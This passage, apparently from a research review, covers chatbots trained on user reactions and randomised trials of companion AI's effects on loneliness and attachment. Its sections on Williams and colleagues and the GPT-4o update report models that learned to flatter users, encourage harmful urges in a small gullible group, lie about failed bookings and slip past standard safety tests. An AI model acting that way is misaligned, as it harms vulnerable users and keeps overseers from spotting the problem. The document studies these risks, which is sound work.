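Shi and colleagues asked people after a conversation whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger next time, a choice nobody had told the chatbot to influence. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70% said they would choose an AI, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. The sample sizes suggest that about 68% of the people assigned to the AI had wanted one in the first place, so their preference hardly moved, while the share among those assigned to a human fell from about 62% to 46%. Most of the gap seems to have come from people discovering that a stranger was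 less judgmental than they had feared.

Random assignment shows that the conversations caused this difference, but five minutes is too short to tell whether it would last. People made their second choice immediately afterwards, as Shi and colleagues point out, with the conversation fresh in their minds. A small effect could build up over months of use, as the bias did over a few hundred sets of faces, or it could fade as the novelty wore off. Shi and colleagues then ran a 28-day trial, in which daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI only when the conversations turned personal.

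## What happens when systems are trained on users' reactions

Some companies choose which chatbot behaviour to keep based on users' reactions, and two have published their methods. The company behind the companion app Chai described its method in 2023, and Meta published a longer account of its own in 2026. Both papers include detailed measures of commercial success but little about how users fared. To look for harm directly, researchers have instead trained models on simulated users.

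### Chai's rule for a good reply

People use Chai to talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make these chatbots more engaging. Hiring people to compare replies is slow and expensive, so they used users' behaviour to label replies instead. A reply counted as good if the user kept writing after it and bad if the conversation ended there. They got the best results by requiring at least two more messages from the user, so that the last two replies in a conversation counted as bad.

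They then trained a reward model to predict this label from the recent conversation and a possible reply. Each time a user wrote, the unchanged chatbot produced several candidate replies, usually four, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. Engineers call this best-of-N selection, where N is the number of candidates.

Irvine and colleagues tested the method on live users, giving some a chatbot with the reward model and others the same chatbot without it. Their abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer and a rise of more than 30% in retention. The 70% is hard to match to the detailed results, where the largest gain is about 54%, partly from switching to a different chatbot. The paper also still has an "X" where a few numbers should be. The rise in retention is relative, so if 10 in every 100 new users would otherwise have come back on the thirtieth day, about 13 would with the reward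 model.

In the 30-day test, the researchers compared three labels, including whether the user kept writing and whether the user accepted the reply rather than pressing a button to get a different one.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
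| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that most lengthened conversations improved retention the least. A company that wants people to come back next month therefore has some reason not to prolong every chat, which weakens the simplest version of the worry that these systems will drift into manipulation. But higher retention, like longer sessions, doesn't show that users were better off.

### Why a calming reply can lose

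Chai's continuation label can lead a reward model to score a calming reply below one that keeps the user talking. Take Ruth, who told a chatbot at midnight that she was certain she had cancer. Suppose the chatbot could either settle her fear or ask what frightens her most about the result. Suppose also that 30% of people in her position send at least two more messages after the calming reply, and 80% do so after the question (these numbers are invented). A reward model that has learned these rates scores the calming reply 0.3 and the question 0.8. Ruth may have closed the app because she felt better and could sleep, but the label would be the same if she had left out of boredom.

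Selection can then make a rare kind of reply common. If one in ten of the chatbot's candidate replies is a question that prolongs the conversation, a set of four will include at least one such question about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), and a set of 16 about 81% of the time. The app will send the question whenever it appears, because it scores highest. In Chai's tests, going from four candidates to 16 lengthened conversations by about a further 14%. The researchers stayed with four because extra candidates cost more and slow the app down.

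The label based on accepting a reply would not penalise the chatbot for calming Ruth, since she would have no reason to ask for a different answer. That might partly explain why this label improved retention more, though Irvine and colleagues did not test this. They also did not report results for distressed users, so the example shows what the continuation label favours but not how often it kept anyone awake.

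### Meta and the trouble with thumbs-up

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers aimed to increase how regularly and how much people used the characters. In week-long tests on randomly chosen users, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in regularity and 19.4% in amount of use.

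The main reward came from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. The team also built models to predict users' own reactions, such as whether someone would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but decided against using these predictions directly as rewards. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so training on it would encourage flattery. They seldom gave one to a clarifying question, so thumbs-ups also favoured long answers over finding out what the person meant. The predictions also depended partly on the type of conversation, such as romantic role play, regardless of the reply's quality.

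Training on users' reactions encourages different behaviour depending on which reaction the company records. The thumbs-up and Chai's continuation label have nearly opposite faults, since the first favours a sweet goodbye and the second penalises any goodbye.

Meta's team pushed the twelfth version too far toward high scores from a reward model based on user conversations. The reward model scored the new version's replies above the old version's in 70.7% of comparisons, more than for any successful version, yet people who used the characters used them 2.9% less. The new version also used far too many emojis. The team now treats any figure above 65% as a warning. That limit protects engagement, but it may not protect users, because a version that kept people up at night talking to it could stay well below 65%.

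Nie and colleagues also found that a chatbot's habit can grow during training even when the reward model cannot detect it. They removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the chatbot was copying and exaggerating the style of earlier messages in its practice conversations. The experiment covered only emojis, but if emotional tone spreads the same way, training could strengthen mirroring even when users do not reward it.

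Meta trains its model on one reply at a time but judges each version on a week of use. Selecting versions this way could bring back a longer-term incentive, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' game.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deliberately created a situation in which some of a chatbot's users approved of replies that harmed them. They call such feedback "gameable", meaning that a system can win approval in ways that harm the person giving it. The company papers don't show what a chatbot would learn from this kind of feedback.

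The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by language models, who gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training on these ratings produced an updated model for the next round. The method needs only single replies marked good or bad, the kind of data that companies get from users for free.

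| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Supporting a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim that it had worked, or put the user off going |
| Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | The user taking the step and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
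| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised the researchers, because the model started out almost entirely well behaved and could find new behaviour only through random variation in its own replies. Models from Google's Gemma-2 family, including one about three times as large, changed in the same way.

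In these first runs, every simulated user gave gameable feedback. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for therapy-style talk, since many people would rate a difficult truth above encouragement to relapse. They therefore made most users sensible and wrote background descriptions for the rest that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harm in that group while treating everyone else properly. It still did this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

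Suppose that 2 of every 100 users approve only of encouragement and the other 98 approve only of good advice. A chatbot that encourages everyone gets 2 thumbs-up, one that gives everyone good advice gets 98, and one that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it approves of gets all 100. Training on approval favours the third chatbot for the same reason it favours other kinds of personalisation.

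Standard tests often missed the change. Scores on published tests for sycophancy (affirming a user's views or actions whether or not they deserve it) and toxic language often barely moved, even when all the users in training were gameable. When only 2% were gameable, the scores matched the original model's. A tester who doesn't resemble the gameable users would see only the good behaviour.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into each round, up to three-quarters of the training data. The model still encouraged harm in therapy-style talk, but its scores on the standard tests improved, so it looked safer than it was. Second, they used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it made the problem harder to see. The model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned instead to talk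 people out of their trips, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write private notes before it replied. In these notes, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it sometimes planned to deceive the user, supposedly for the user's own benefit. It rarely stated an openly harmful motive, so a company that searched the notes for malice would miss most of the harmful advice. Under the definition of intent that Franklin, Tomei and Gorman use, planning to deceive would be some evidence that the model intended to manipulate. But a model's notes do not always reflect how it arrives at its reply, and these may be justifications that it learned along with the behaviour.

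### How far to trust simulated users

An obvious objection is that Williams and colleagues built the harmful incentive into the feedback. They chose settings where they expected problems, and they acknowledge that the risky-advice setting is unrealistic because the simulated user enjoys the harmful choice and rates the chatbot more highly afterwards. Real people often don't rate replies, and those who would reward harmful advice may be harder to identify.

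The researchers reply that only a small minority of real users would need to give such feedback. They also argue that repeatedly training and deploying such a model with real people would be expensive and might be unethical. They instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues, who trained models on evaluators' approval and found that the models got better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right. Paid evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the evaluator who will judge its reply.

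This is a good argument that targeted manipulation can arise, but it doesn't establish how often it would. Real conversations provide some evidence for the premise. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average one. The simulations can't show whether those ratings are consistent enough for a model to learn from.

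Simulated users may also prefer different replies from real ones. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compares 1.17 million answers from three online platforms with answels that language models wrote to attract different levels of engagement. To attract more engagement, the models added evidence and step-by-step reasoning, whereas engagement with the real answers was more closely associated with emotional and expressive writing. If the same is true of chatbots, simulated users could underestimate how strongly real feedback favours emotional replies. However, public answers that attract many readers are quite different from private conversations.

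El and Zou (2025) got a weaker result of the same kind in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Most kinds of harmful content became more common, but usually by only a percentage point or two. For example, misleading sales pitches from one model rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Disinformation in social media posts nearly tripled for one model, from 1.7% to 4.8%, but fell for the other, from 7.8% to as low as 5.5%.

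In 925 comparisons, real people preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the original model's 56% of the time. Persuasive skill learned from simulated customers can therefore carry over to humans, at least in advertising. The experiment did not involve conversations, so it doesn't show that emotional manipulation would carry over too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known real case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was flattering people and also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Replies that fuel anger could set off the kind of growing loop described in the toy model.

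OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

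A small change in how much users' ratings count towards the total reward can change which reply scores higher, even if nobody decides that the model should flatter people and both signals stay the same. Suppose, with invented scores, that an honest reply gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply gets 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the honest reply scores 0.68 and the flattering reply 0.62. At 45%, the scores are reversed.

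OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the checks. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded well.

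Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a harsher account from a New York Times investigation. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but others overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. If that account is right, the behaviour may have arisen by drift, but people decided to release it after being warned.

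OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, four days after the release began. The flattery was blatant enough to spot quickly. A model that had become only slightly worse at disagreeing with people might have stayed in use much longer.

The trouble had begun before the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, describes a wave of puzzling emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A press report quoted in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* attributes much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times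 a day. Some staff had warned against relying too much on those choices. The version that OpenAI restored was therefore probably also a product of training on users' reactions, though a less extreme one.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. But the episode does show that a leading company's normal tests can give encouraging results for a harmful change.

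Users' reactions can also work against a fix. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. By then only about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, perhaps 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026). Some of them objected that the newer model was not on the same wavelength, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. Training only on reactions like these would tend to remove such safeguards.

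### The cost of warmth

Training can make a chatbot less truthful even if nobody rewards false answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations with people in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then asked them questions with known answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

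The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four sets of questions.) The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but anger and happiness made no significant difference. When users stated a mistaken belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

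To check that warmth was responsible, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Warm replies were shorter, but that explained little of the gap. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. As with Williams and colleagues' models, a company that ran only the usual tests could easily miss the change.

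Ibrahim and colleagues counted validating language as part of warmth, so some of the agreement may have come directly from the training examples rather than as a side effect of sounding friendly. They also acknowledge that real users may rarely combine an expression of feeling with a factual question. Simply instructing the models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately made their models warm, so their experiment does not show that training on users' reactions would do the same. But users' reactions can favour warmth. In a pilot by Brun, Liu and colleagues, people were more willing to return to a chatbot that adapted to their emotions. A company that trained on return visits could therefore end up with a less accurate chatbot even if it never rewarded an error. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, sad users got the worst answers,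 and they are also the people for whom a warm reply seems most appropriate.

### Remedies within training

Companies can continue to train on users' reactions but give them less influence. Meta uses predicted thumbs-up ratings and continued conversations only to help choose example replies for the model to imitate, not as a direct reward. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases. These changes make it more likely that someone notices a problem, but they do not remove the incentive that produced it.

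Feedback could also cover a longer period. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it gave no results at that point. The idea is sensible, since flattery may please people today and annoy them within a month. Chai's 30-day test also suggests that a longer measure can favour different replies.

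Long-term satisfaction is still a reaction, and people can be satisfied with a chatbot that has gradually replaced their friends. In the theoretical models, training over a longer horizon can also increase a system's incentive to change what its users want. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps of a conversation and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. However, they attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve. It would probably be safer to ask users later about things such as whether they are sleeping, whether they see their friends and whether the original problem got better. Those answers would be slower and more intrusive to collect than a thumbs-up, and a chatbot could still influence some of them.

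Developers can also directly reward the behaviour they want. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, but leave open whether this would preserve both qualities. OpenAI's later retraining on emotional reliance suggests that developers can reduce how much a chatbot encourages attachment if they measure it.

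Outsiders could not easily check any of these remedies. A model that has learned to exploit a small group may misbehave only in conversations like those where that group rewarded it. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend that developers inspect the model's replies to the kinds of conversation it was trained on, as well as its scores on public tests. Normally only the developer has those conversations, so an independent auditor would need access to them.

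## What weeks of use do: randomised trials

Training on users' reactions can produce a warm, agreeable chatbot, and people often feel better after talking to one. Short experiments can't show whether those people are better off a month later. Three large trials therefore randomly assigned people to different chatbots and had them talk to these regularly for three or four weeks. The trials varied how hard the chatbot tried to befriend people, whether it typed or spoke, and how readily it agreed with them.

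### A dial for friendliness

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a trial led by Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led the paper on socioaffective alignment. It tests relationship-seeking, which is behaviour that invites a bond with the user, such as an AI talking about itself, simulating feelings or showing a personal interest in the user. Kirk's team wanted to vary this behaviour in small steps, as a drug trial varies the dose. Written instructions to the chatbot were too fragile, because a participant could ask it to behave differently. In simulated conversations, such requests shifted the behaviour of chatbots following written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale.

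The team changed the model's internal workings instead. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it picks the next word. The researchers added a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model that outsiders can modify. If the activations are *h* and the vector is *v*, the later layers receive *h* + *λv*, where *λ* sets the strength.

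The researchers found *v* using about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the other less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. The chatbot was warmest at a strength of 1, behaved as Meta had trained it at 0, and was formal and distant at −1. Requests to change its manner now moved it by less than a quarter of a point, even at strengths beyond that range. In a preliminary study, 297 people perceived a steady increase in relationship-seeking as the strength rose, with little loss of coherence.

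The vector also made the model more sycophantic, raising its score on tests of sycophancy from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trial used only strengths between −1 and 1, but its friendlier chatbots were probably also more flattering, so we can't attribute every effect to friendliness.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About nine in ten of those who started reached the end. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and about 87% of them answered a follow-up survey a month later.

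### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. Kirk's team measured liking by asking after each conversation how likeable and engaging the AI was. They measured wanting mainly by asking each week how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over, a feeling they call separation distress.

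The table compares the two relationship-seeking chatbots with the two relationship-avoiding ones. All ratings are on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Average lead of relationship-seeking AI | What happened to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 | Shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful the AI was | 0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 | Shrank |
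| Separation distress | 6.0 | Grew |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 | Measured only before and after the month |

Novelty wearing off explains only about half of the fall in the friendly chatbots' lead from 11 points to 4. The friendly chatbots became slightly less engaging with each session, while people warmed to the distant ones at about the same rate. A company that trains on ratings of first conversations will therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly chatbot later. Training on later ratings would weaken the incentive to make chatbots friendly but would not reverse it, since the friendly ones were still ahead in the twentieth session.

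Separation distress grew mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose their chatbot for good. Missing someone is also a normal part of friendship, and early excitement fades even in good relationships. Kirk's team argue that this attachment differed from friendship because participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, whereas people should feel more understood as a friendship deepens.

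A moderate strength of 0.5 had the largest effects on engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship. The friendliest version put people off somewhat, perhaps because it showed too much emotion or claimed experiences a machine could not have had. The risk of annoying users may therefore keep a company from making its chatbot gushing, but not from choosing the level that produces the most attachment.

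At the end, participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot for no extra pay. Overall, 44% did, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had only one session. But how often people said goodbye did not differ significantly on average between the friendly and distant chatbots, partly because many people also said goodbye to the most distant one. This was the trial's only measure of behaviour rather than self-report, and it only partly supports the ratings.

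The researchers also fitted a trend to each participant's liking and wanting. Both rose in 45% of people and both fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. Kirk's team treat this last pattern as a possible early sign of dependence. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person showed this pattern. There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly chatbot instead of politics with a distant one.

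One in 23 is about four percentage points. Based on the published odds ratio, the pattern appeared in roughly 21% of people with a distant chatbot and 25% of those with a friendly one, so most people who showed it with a friendly chatbot would probably have shown it with a distant one too. The evidence for the one-in-23 figure is also borderline, because the researchers tested only for an increase. The evidence for the one-in-11 figure is much stronger. Both figures depend only on the direction of each person's trend, so someone who liked the chatbot slightly less and missed it slightly more counts the same as someone whose feelings changed a lot.

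### Health, memory and newer models

After four weeks, relationship-seeking had made no detectable difference to emotional health (anxiety, depression and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social contact). The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.05 standard deviations. This rules out all but very small average effects, good or bad, though a few people could still have been seriously harmed.

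People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the single-session group suggests that those who discussed politics had improved, while those who discussed personal matters had stayed about the same. Kirk's team therefore suspect that personal conversations led to a missed benefit more than direct harm, though they did not assign people at random between the two studies.

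People clearly noticed the chatbot's memory, but it mostly had no effect on how much they liked the chatbot, how attached they became or how healthy they were. Memory did make them see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14 points for relationship-seeking. Even when the chatbot remembered nothing, a friendly manner raised people's ratings of its memory by 13 points.

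Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some chatbots used summaries of earlier conversations, some used a personal survey, and others had no information about the user. Repeated use changed how close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. These trials are some evidence against the idea that people become attached to a chatbot because of its stored profile of them, but a profile built from a few hours of conversation contains little compared with one built over years.

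When Akbulut and colleagues read the conversations from a pilot with 119 people, they also noticed that their model sometimes escalated the emotional content, though nobody had asked it to. They rewrote its instructions and checked that this had solved the problem before the main study began.

Ordinary chatbots have become more relationship-seeking. Kirk's team gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score how relationship-seeking the replies were from 1 to 10. Scores rose by almost one point a year. The median 2025 model matched the trial's chatbot when that was set to a strength of 0.28, which is more than halfway from Llama's normal behaviour to the level with the largest effects.

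This trend fits the idea that training on users' ratings favours friendliness, but companies may also have chosen friendlier personalities deliberately. The scores cover only single replies, and the sample stops in 2025. Developers can change how their models behave, as OpenAI did when it retrained ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people.

### Text, voice and heavy use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial that accompanied OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes or more a day. They were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The researchers measured their loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and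 problematic use of ChatGPT.

According to the paper's discussion, voice was associated with less dependence and less problematic use than text at average levels of use. People who were already dependent at the start also ended the month less dependent with the engaging voice than with text. But according to the abstract, none of the assigned conditions had significant effects. With three kinds of chatbot, three kinds of conversation and four outcomes, a few favourable comparisons could easily arise by chance, so these results only hint at a benefit from an engaging voice.

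The lack of a clear effect is still informative because the chatbots behaved quite differently. An automatic classifier judged 43% of the engaging voice's messages empathetic, compared with 29% of the neutral voice's. Using the more empathetic voice for a month made no detectable overall difference to how lonely or dependent people became.

People who talked for longer did worse on all four outcomes, whichever chatbot they had. Longer use may not be the cause, because people decided for themselves how long to talk. The researchers accounted for how lonely and dependent each person was at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a result. To find out whether heavy use does harm, a trial would have to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour.

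The trial also had no group without AI. Participants were on average less lonely at the end than at the beginning, but Fang and colleagues can't tell whether this was because of ChatGPT or something else, such as the time of year.

In their exploratory analyses, people who felt that the AI was affected by their emotions and shared them were slightly more dependent on it at the end. Those who felt that it recognised their distress and cared about it spent slightly more time with other people. The researchers measured these impressions only at the end, so dependence may have shaped them. Still, the findings suggest that seeming to share a feeling and responding to it with concern may have different effects.

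Shi and colleagues later analysed whom participants would rather talk to about personal issues. Among those who had daily personal conversations with ChatGPT, preference for AI rose by 11.6% and preference for humans fell by 10.3%. Among those who had open-ended conversations, preference for AI rose by 9.5% and preference for humans fell by 5.4%. Preferences hardly changed among people who discussed non-personal topics. Because the researchers had assigned the topics at random, this is better evidence of cause than the link with heavy use, though people's stated preferences may not match what they do.

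Kirk's trial had a similar result. Compared with political conversations, a month of emotional ones raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship by 7.5 points. A single session had no significant effect a month later, so the increase seems to depend on repetition.

### An adviser who agrees

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested how an AI's agreement affects users. Their main trial followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Most of them had 12 conversations about personal problems with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported whatever the user thought, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one raised objections. A fourth group had no assigned AI.

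People with the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their social lives than those with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ detectably in how much time they spent with other people.

The researchers attribute the drop in satisfaction to the chatbot raising the standard for feeling understood. People who used the neutral chatbot felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but among those who used the sycophantic one the gap was only 0.13. This narrowing accounted statistically for about 41% of the drop. Two shorter experiments support the idea. In one, people said they looked for emotional support and validation far more from those close to them than from AI. In the other, people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected it to take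 more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them.

A competing explanation is that a chatbot which always takes the user's side might turn people against their friends. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with 1,099 people and found no increase in blame towards the other person, but the experiment covered only a single conversation.

The drop in satisfaction is a tentative finding. Satisfaction was a pre-planned exploratory measure, and three of the trial's four main outcomes showed no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots. The researchers measured satisfaction in the weekly surveys, but the group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, so we can't tell whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. They also chose topics where the user might be about to do something unwise,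 such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Agreement probably makes less difference in everyday conversation.

The fourth main outcome was whom people would ask for advice. They still preferred friends and family to the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. The shift appeared early and persisted, which looks more like a quick adjustment than an escalating change. But people did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

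In a separate study, 500 people had a short exchange with each of the three chatbots, which were unlabelled, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. In the main trial, people kept rating the sycophantic chatbot as more understanding and more helpful throughout. A company that let users pick a style, or trained on their choices, would probably end up with chatbots that agree with users more.

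### Do companions relieve loneliness?

The best-known evidence of benefit is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School. People talked to a friendly chatbot every day for a week and rated their loneliness before and after each conversation. Their ratings averaged 36.6 before and about 7.6 points lower after. Knowledge at Wharton describes a related experiment with three versions of a chatbot. The intentionally useless version had no effect on loneliness, the helpful but unemotional version reduced it a little, and the warm, empathetic version reduced it most, by about as much as talking to a person.

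This is good evidence that an empathetic conversation relieves loneliness for a while, but weaker evidence of a lasting change, because loneliness also declined gradually over the week in the comparison group, which had no chatbot. The researchers suggest that people may have felt cared for because of the daily check-ins.

Trials that gave the comparison group something to do have generally found smaller effects. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive AI, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot eased bad moods more than the journal did, but it didn't reduce loneliness any more than the journal.

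The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, yet students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks that people need the chance to give support as well as receive it. If that is right, making chatbots better at reading and answering emotion would not close the gap. But students have plenty of potential friends nearby, and the researchers acknowledge that a chatbot might help isolated older people more. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but describes no comparison group.

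*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games over three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against claims that companions are inherently addictive, but a trial of this size could easily miss an effect as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found.

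In the largest trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, 2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a comparison group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov puts the trial's total size at 12,365 people. Those who had the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the comparison group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

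Unlike the three main trials, this one can show what happens when people talk to AI about personal matters more than they otherwise would. But it was large enough to detect tiny changes. Its registered plan, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), put the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect at 0.06 standard deviations, which is also the difference between emotional and political conversations in Kirk's trial.

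The AI may not be the cause, either. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation might prolong brooding and leave someone slightly less inclined to go out or call a friend. Writing about one's problems in a diary for a month might do the same, but the trial had no diary group for comparison. Participants also had to talk every day, whether or not they felt the need. In an earlier experiment by Shi and colleagues, support from AI worked better for people who had wanted it, so an assigned daily conversation may help less than one a person seeks out.

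Apps designed to improve mental health have better results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week trial of an AI app called Flourish with 486 students at three American institutions, including a comparison group on a waiting list. Students with the app reported less loneliness, a stronger sense of belonging and more positive feelings. Two of the researchers, including the lead author, work for the company that makes the app.

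Another chatbot, Therabot, treated people with diagnosed conditions. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among participants with depression. In all, 106 people used the app and 104 were on a waiting list. Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, and people who know they are waiting for help may feel worse than people doing another activity. Even so, the results for Flourish and Therabot are a good reason not to treat every emotionally responsive chatbot as a risk.
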